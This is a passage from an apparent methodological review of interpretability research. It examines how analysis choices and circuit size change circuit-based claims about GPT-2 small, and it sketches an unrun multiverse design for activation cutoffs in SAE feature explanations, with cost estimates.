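Circuits with ten connections make up a third of the specifications, but accuracy at the smallest sizes was only about 51%, and guessing between two names would give 50%. An analyst who checked accuracy would probably have rejected many of them. Excluding all ten-connection circuits as well hardly changes the equal-size flip rate, which is about 46% for circuits with 20 to 2,000 connections. If the claim names only the layers and not the circuit size, the flip rate among all circuits of equal size is still 27.1%.

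Pooling circuits of different sizes also reversed a comparison with chance. The study drew random sets of connections with the same sizes as the discovered circuits and converted them into claims by the same rules. Over all pairs, claims from the random circuits disagreed less often than claims from the discovered ones. The reason can be worked out from the numbers at each size.

| Pairs of circuits | Share of all pairs | Flip rate, discovered | Flip rate, random |
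|---|---|---|---|
| Same size | 21% | 27% | 42% |
| Different sizes | 79% | 85% | 74% |
| All | 100% | 73% | 68% |

GPT-2 small has 156 components, and a random set of 1,000 or more connections reaches all of them. Every random circuit of that size or larger therefore leads to the same claim. Random circuits look consistent only because they are spread over the whole network. Discovered circuits are more concentrated, so the claims they lead to change more with size. Four fifths of all pairs of circuits differ in size, so those pairs determine the total.

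The study therefore rejected its pre-registered prediction about random circuits but did not treat the direction of the difference as a finding. It also concluded that discovered circuits are more stable than random ones of equal size. This holds on average and for circuits with up to 200 connections, but discovered circuits disagree more often than random ones at 500, 1,000 and 2,000 connections.

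### Whether different circuits do the same thing

Two analysts could describe different circuits and both be right. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports that circuits with almost no overlap can each perform the same task faithfully, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) argues that structurally different circuits can carry out the same computation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examines whether the field's criteria guarantee a unique explanation. If circuits are interchangeable, a high flip rate may reflect the wording of the claims more than any disagreement over how the model works.

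In the pre-registered study, the median overlap between circuits, measured as the intersection over union (IoU) of their connections, was 4%. IoU cannot exceed the smaller circuit's size divided by the larger's, so a circuit with 10 connections and one with 10,000 can overlap by at most 0.1%. Given the circuit sizes in the study, more than half of all pairs have a maximum IoU of 5% or less. If the median covers all pairs, it could not have exceeded 5% even if every small circuit had been part of every larger one, so the 4% figure is no evidence that the circuits are structurally different.

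The other measurement is stronger. The study checked whether circuits get the same sentences right, using Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{agreement expected by chance}}{1 - \text{agreement expected by chance}}$$

Two circuits agreed on 60.3% of sentences, but circuits with their accuracy would agree on about 59.7% by chance, so kappa was only 0.015. Kappa stayed below 0.05 at every circuit size. If the circuits all carried out the same computation, they should tend to fail on the same difficult sentences.

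Kappa is less informative for the smallest and largest circuits. The smallest perform close to chance, and two circuits that guess have a kappa of zero whatever their structure. The largest are right about 95% of the time, so kappa depends on a few errors, which could come from small disturbances to one shared mechanism. The result is evidence against full interchangeability, but it doesn't show that accurate circuits work in different ways.

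Some comparisons between circuits change less with the method than overlap does. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained small models to choose the next step in simple logical proofs. The ten top-ranked attention heads in a model's circuits overlapped strongly with those in a version of the model in which most weights were zero. Much of that overlap came from the tie-breaking rule, which always picked the same heads among those with equal scores, and the overlap fell sharply when ties were broken at random. But the order of the training conditions by circuit size stayed the same when the researchers repeated the search or represented the heads differently. For one type of circuit, the two representations also gave the same order across a range of pruning cutoffs.

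### How far the flip rate generalises

The study discarded 52.3% of its specifications because they produced no usable claim, and the losses were uneven across options. The surviving specifications therefore over-represent certain metrics, and the choice of metric has the largest effect. One of the seven circuit search methods did not run. Reporting these failures was reasonable, since repairing them after seeing the results would have introduced new choices, but the 73.2% figure covers only the specifications that worked, not the full grid that the study planned.

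The study's flip rate is not necessarily a lower bound, although the study calls it one because the software lacked some defensible options. Adding an option raises the flip rate if it leads to new claims, but lowers it if most of the specifications that use it agree with the most common claim.

All of the results also come from one small model and one task. The study pre-registered a replication on Pythia-160M, with 924 runs and criteria for failure to replicate, but had not begun those runs when it reported the GPT-2 results. It is therefore still unknown whether the flip rate would be similar in another model.

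### An illustrative design for activation cutoffs

No published study seems to have done the same for activation cutoffs. The closest is by van der Ben and colleagues, who kept their firing cutoffs and target number of examples fixed. Tian and colleagues repeated their main analysis with different cutoffs for one filter and found the same trends. This suggests that the trends don't depend on that filter's cutoff, but it can't show the effect of changing several choices together. The design below is an illustration that nobody has run.

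| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Firing threshold | Above zero; 1% of the feature's maximum; 10% of the maximum; strongest tenth of nonzero activations |
| Sampling rule for the explainer's examples | Strongest; random; equal numbers from each quantile |
| Number of examples for the explainer | 10; 20; 40; 60 |
| Inactive test passages | Random; passages that activate similar features |
| Minimum number of active passages | 10; 200 |

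Crossing these gives 4 × 3 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 192 specifications. The sampling rules and example counts are those Paulo and colleagues tested one at a time. The thresholds of zero, 1% and 10% come from the published pipelines, and the top tenth is the highest of the deciles Paulo and colleagues use for scoring. *MAxBench* (2026) also uses quantile thresholds, trying several for each feature when it looks for features that separate a concept from other text. EleutherAI experimented with inactive passages from similar features. The minimum of ten is the stricter requirement van der Ben and colleagues considered, and 200 is the level Paulo and colleagues used to count rarely active features.

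A feature with ten active passages can't supply 20, 40 or 60 examples, so the lower minimum works only with an example count of ten. Dropping the impossible combinations removes 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 72 specifications and leaves 120. The 96 with the higher minimum form a complete grid, which a method like DECIDE needs. The lower minimum also hides the effect of sampling for the rarest features, because all three sampling rules give the same examples when a feature has exactly ten active passages.

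Other combinations look different but give identical results. An SAE's cutoff has already removed the weakest activations, so a firing threshold below it changes nothing. In one of the BatchTopK SAEs in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026), the fixed cutoff that replaced the ranking after training was 0.785. A threshold at 1% of a feature's maximum activation would give different results from a threshold of zero only if that maximum exceeded 78.5. For all other features, at most 90 of the 120 specifications are distinct, and counting the duplicates would make results look more consistent than they are.

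The thresholds are also nested, like the cutoffs Parekh warns about. A passage active at the highest threshold is active at all of them, so agreement across thresholds adds no support beyond what the strictest one provides.

### What to hold fixed and what to report

The language model, corpus, passage length, explainer, scorer, prompts and features should stay the same throughout. If features with fewer than 200 active passages are dropped at a higher threshold, the average score can change because different features remain. The main comparison should therefore use only features with at least 200 active passages at all four thresholds, with a separate count of the features lost at each threshold. Test passages should come from a part of the corpus that is never given to the explainer.

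The researcher would also have to rerun at least one specification with several new random seeds. Fixing the seed made almost no difference in the circuit study, but in the experiments by van der Ben and colleagues, the random draw of examples was among the largest influences on explanation scores. If rerunning the same specification often changes a label, equally frequent changes between specifications are not evidence that the cutoffs matter.

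The label is the hardest outcome to compare, because two explanations can use different words for the same pattern. The circuit study avoided this problem by converting circuits into fixed statements, but no rules exist for converting free text this way. One solution is to give the scorer each explanation and compare which test passages it marks as active. In the wine example, with 100 active passages and 100 random inactive ones, a perfect scorer would mark 40 passages for "red wine" and about 91 for "wine", including the same 40. The two explanations would agree on about 75% of passages, with a kappa of 0.46. Reporting kappa directly avoids choosing another cutoff for when two labels count as the same.

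A lower score can reflect a worse explanation or a harder test. To distinguish the two, researchers should test every explanation on the same passages and record the true activations. They can then score the same predictions twice, once with the specification's own threshold and once with a threshold common to all specifications. If only the first score changes across specifications, the cutoff has changed the test but not the explanation. The share of active passages should also be the same at each threshold, because precision and F1 depend on it. Like circuit size, this share changes with the analysis choices along with the result, and pooling over it can reverse a comparison.

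To test whether cutoffs change the ranking of SAEs, the researcher would run the grid on two or more SAEs and report how often each comes out ahead, and by how much relative to sampling error. Detection and fuzzing need separate rankings. The standard SAE for Pythia scored clearly higher than the Matryoshka SAE on simulation, but van der Ben and colleagues found that the two scored almost the same on fuzzing. Some changes in rank would be noise, since few of the metrics Chanin tested could reliably separate variants of one type of SAE.

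Averaging over the whole grid would hide much of this. Bensmail (2026), in *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, shows the danger with 10,000 simple models that distinguish tumours from normal tissue and differ in how strongly training penalises large weights. The strongly and weakly penalised models are almost equally accurate but rely on different genes. Bensmail simulated researchers who each average the importance of genes over a range of penalties and report the top 50. The average's closest match among the models depended mainly on where the researcher centred the range (rank correlation 0.92). One gene was in the top 50 of strongly penalised models in 73 of 100 data splits but appeared in none of 50 simulated reports. Similarly, a grid with three low firing thresholds and one high one will favour labels for the whole activation range because more specifications test that range.

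The thresholds and the kinds of inactive passage partly define the question, so pooling results across them invites the equivalence criticism. The 96 specifications in the complete grid can instead form eight multiverses, one for each combination of threshold and kind of inactive passage. Each would contain 12 specifications that differ only in the examples the explainer sees. The ten-example option scored slightly worse in earlier tests, so someone looking for the best explanation could drop it, but someone checking published findings needs it because published pipelines use it.

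Because so many summaries are possible, researchers should also choose the main ones in advance. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) applies specification curves to safety tests of language models and reports a primary set of 18 specifications separately from an exploratory set of 384.

### Estimating the cost

Van der Ben and colleagues note that the computation required generally grows with the number of setups, conditions and features multiplied together. It falls if the researcher can apply some choices to stored results. Parekh ran the attribution once per prompt and then pruned the stored graph repeatedly, which added only 5.5% to the running time. The circuit study got 12 specifications from each of its 1,320 runs, for a total of 15,840.

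In the illustrative design, only the firing threshold, sampling rule and example count change the explainer's input, so each feature needs 4 × 3 × 4 = 48 explanations instead of 192. For 250 features, about the number van der Ben and colleagues aimed for, the total is 12,000 explanations. With an average of 32.5 examples per explanation and 32 tokens per example, the input totals about 12 million tokens.

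Scoring takes far more compute. If the scorer tests each explanation on 100 active passages, 100 random inactive ones and 100 from similar features, it makes 3.6 million judgements and reads about 115 million tokens, not counting instructions. A second SAE doubles the total. Each rare feature that passes only the lower minimum adds 12 explanations.

If the 100 active passages come equally from all deciles, only about ten still count as active when the threshold is the top tenth. Recall measured on ten passages has a standard error of about 0.13 if true recall is 0.8. Adding more strongly activating passages for that threshold would take less work than enlarging the whole test.

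A pilot with 25 features would need about 13 million tokens per SAE and would show which choices change labels more than rerunning the pipeline does. For researchers who can't run the grid, van der Ben and colleagues propose a smaller stability check: repeat the evaluation with several random draws of examples, and treat the scores with caution if the intraclass correlation is below 0.5 or if the lists of top features overlap less than twice as much as expected by chance. This check can reveal unreliable scores, but it can't detect labels that depend on the activation cutoff, because every draw uses the same cutoff.
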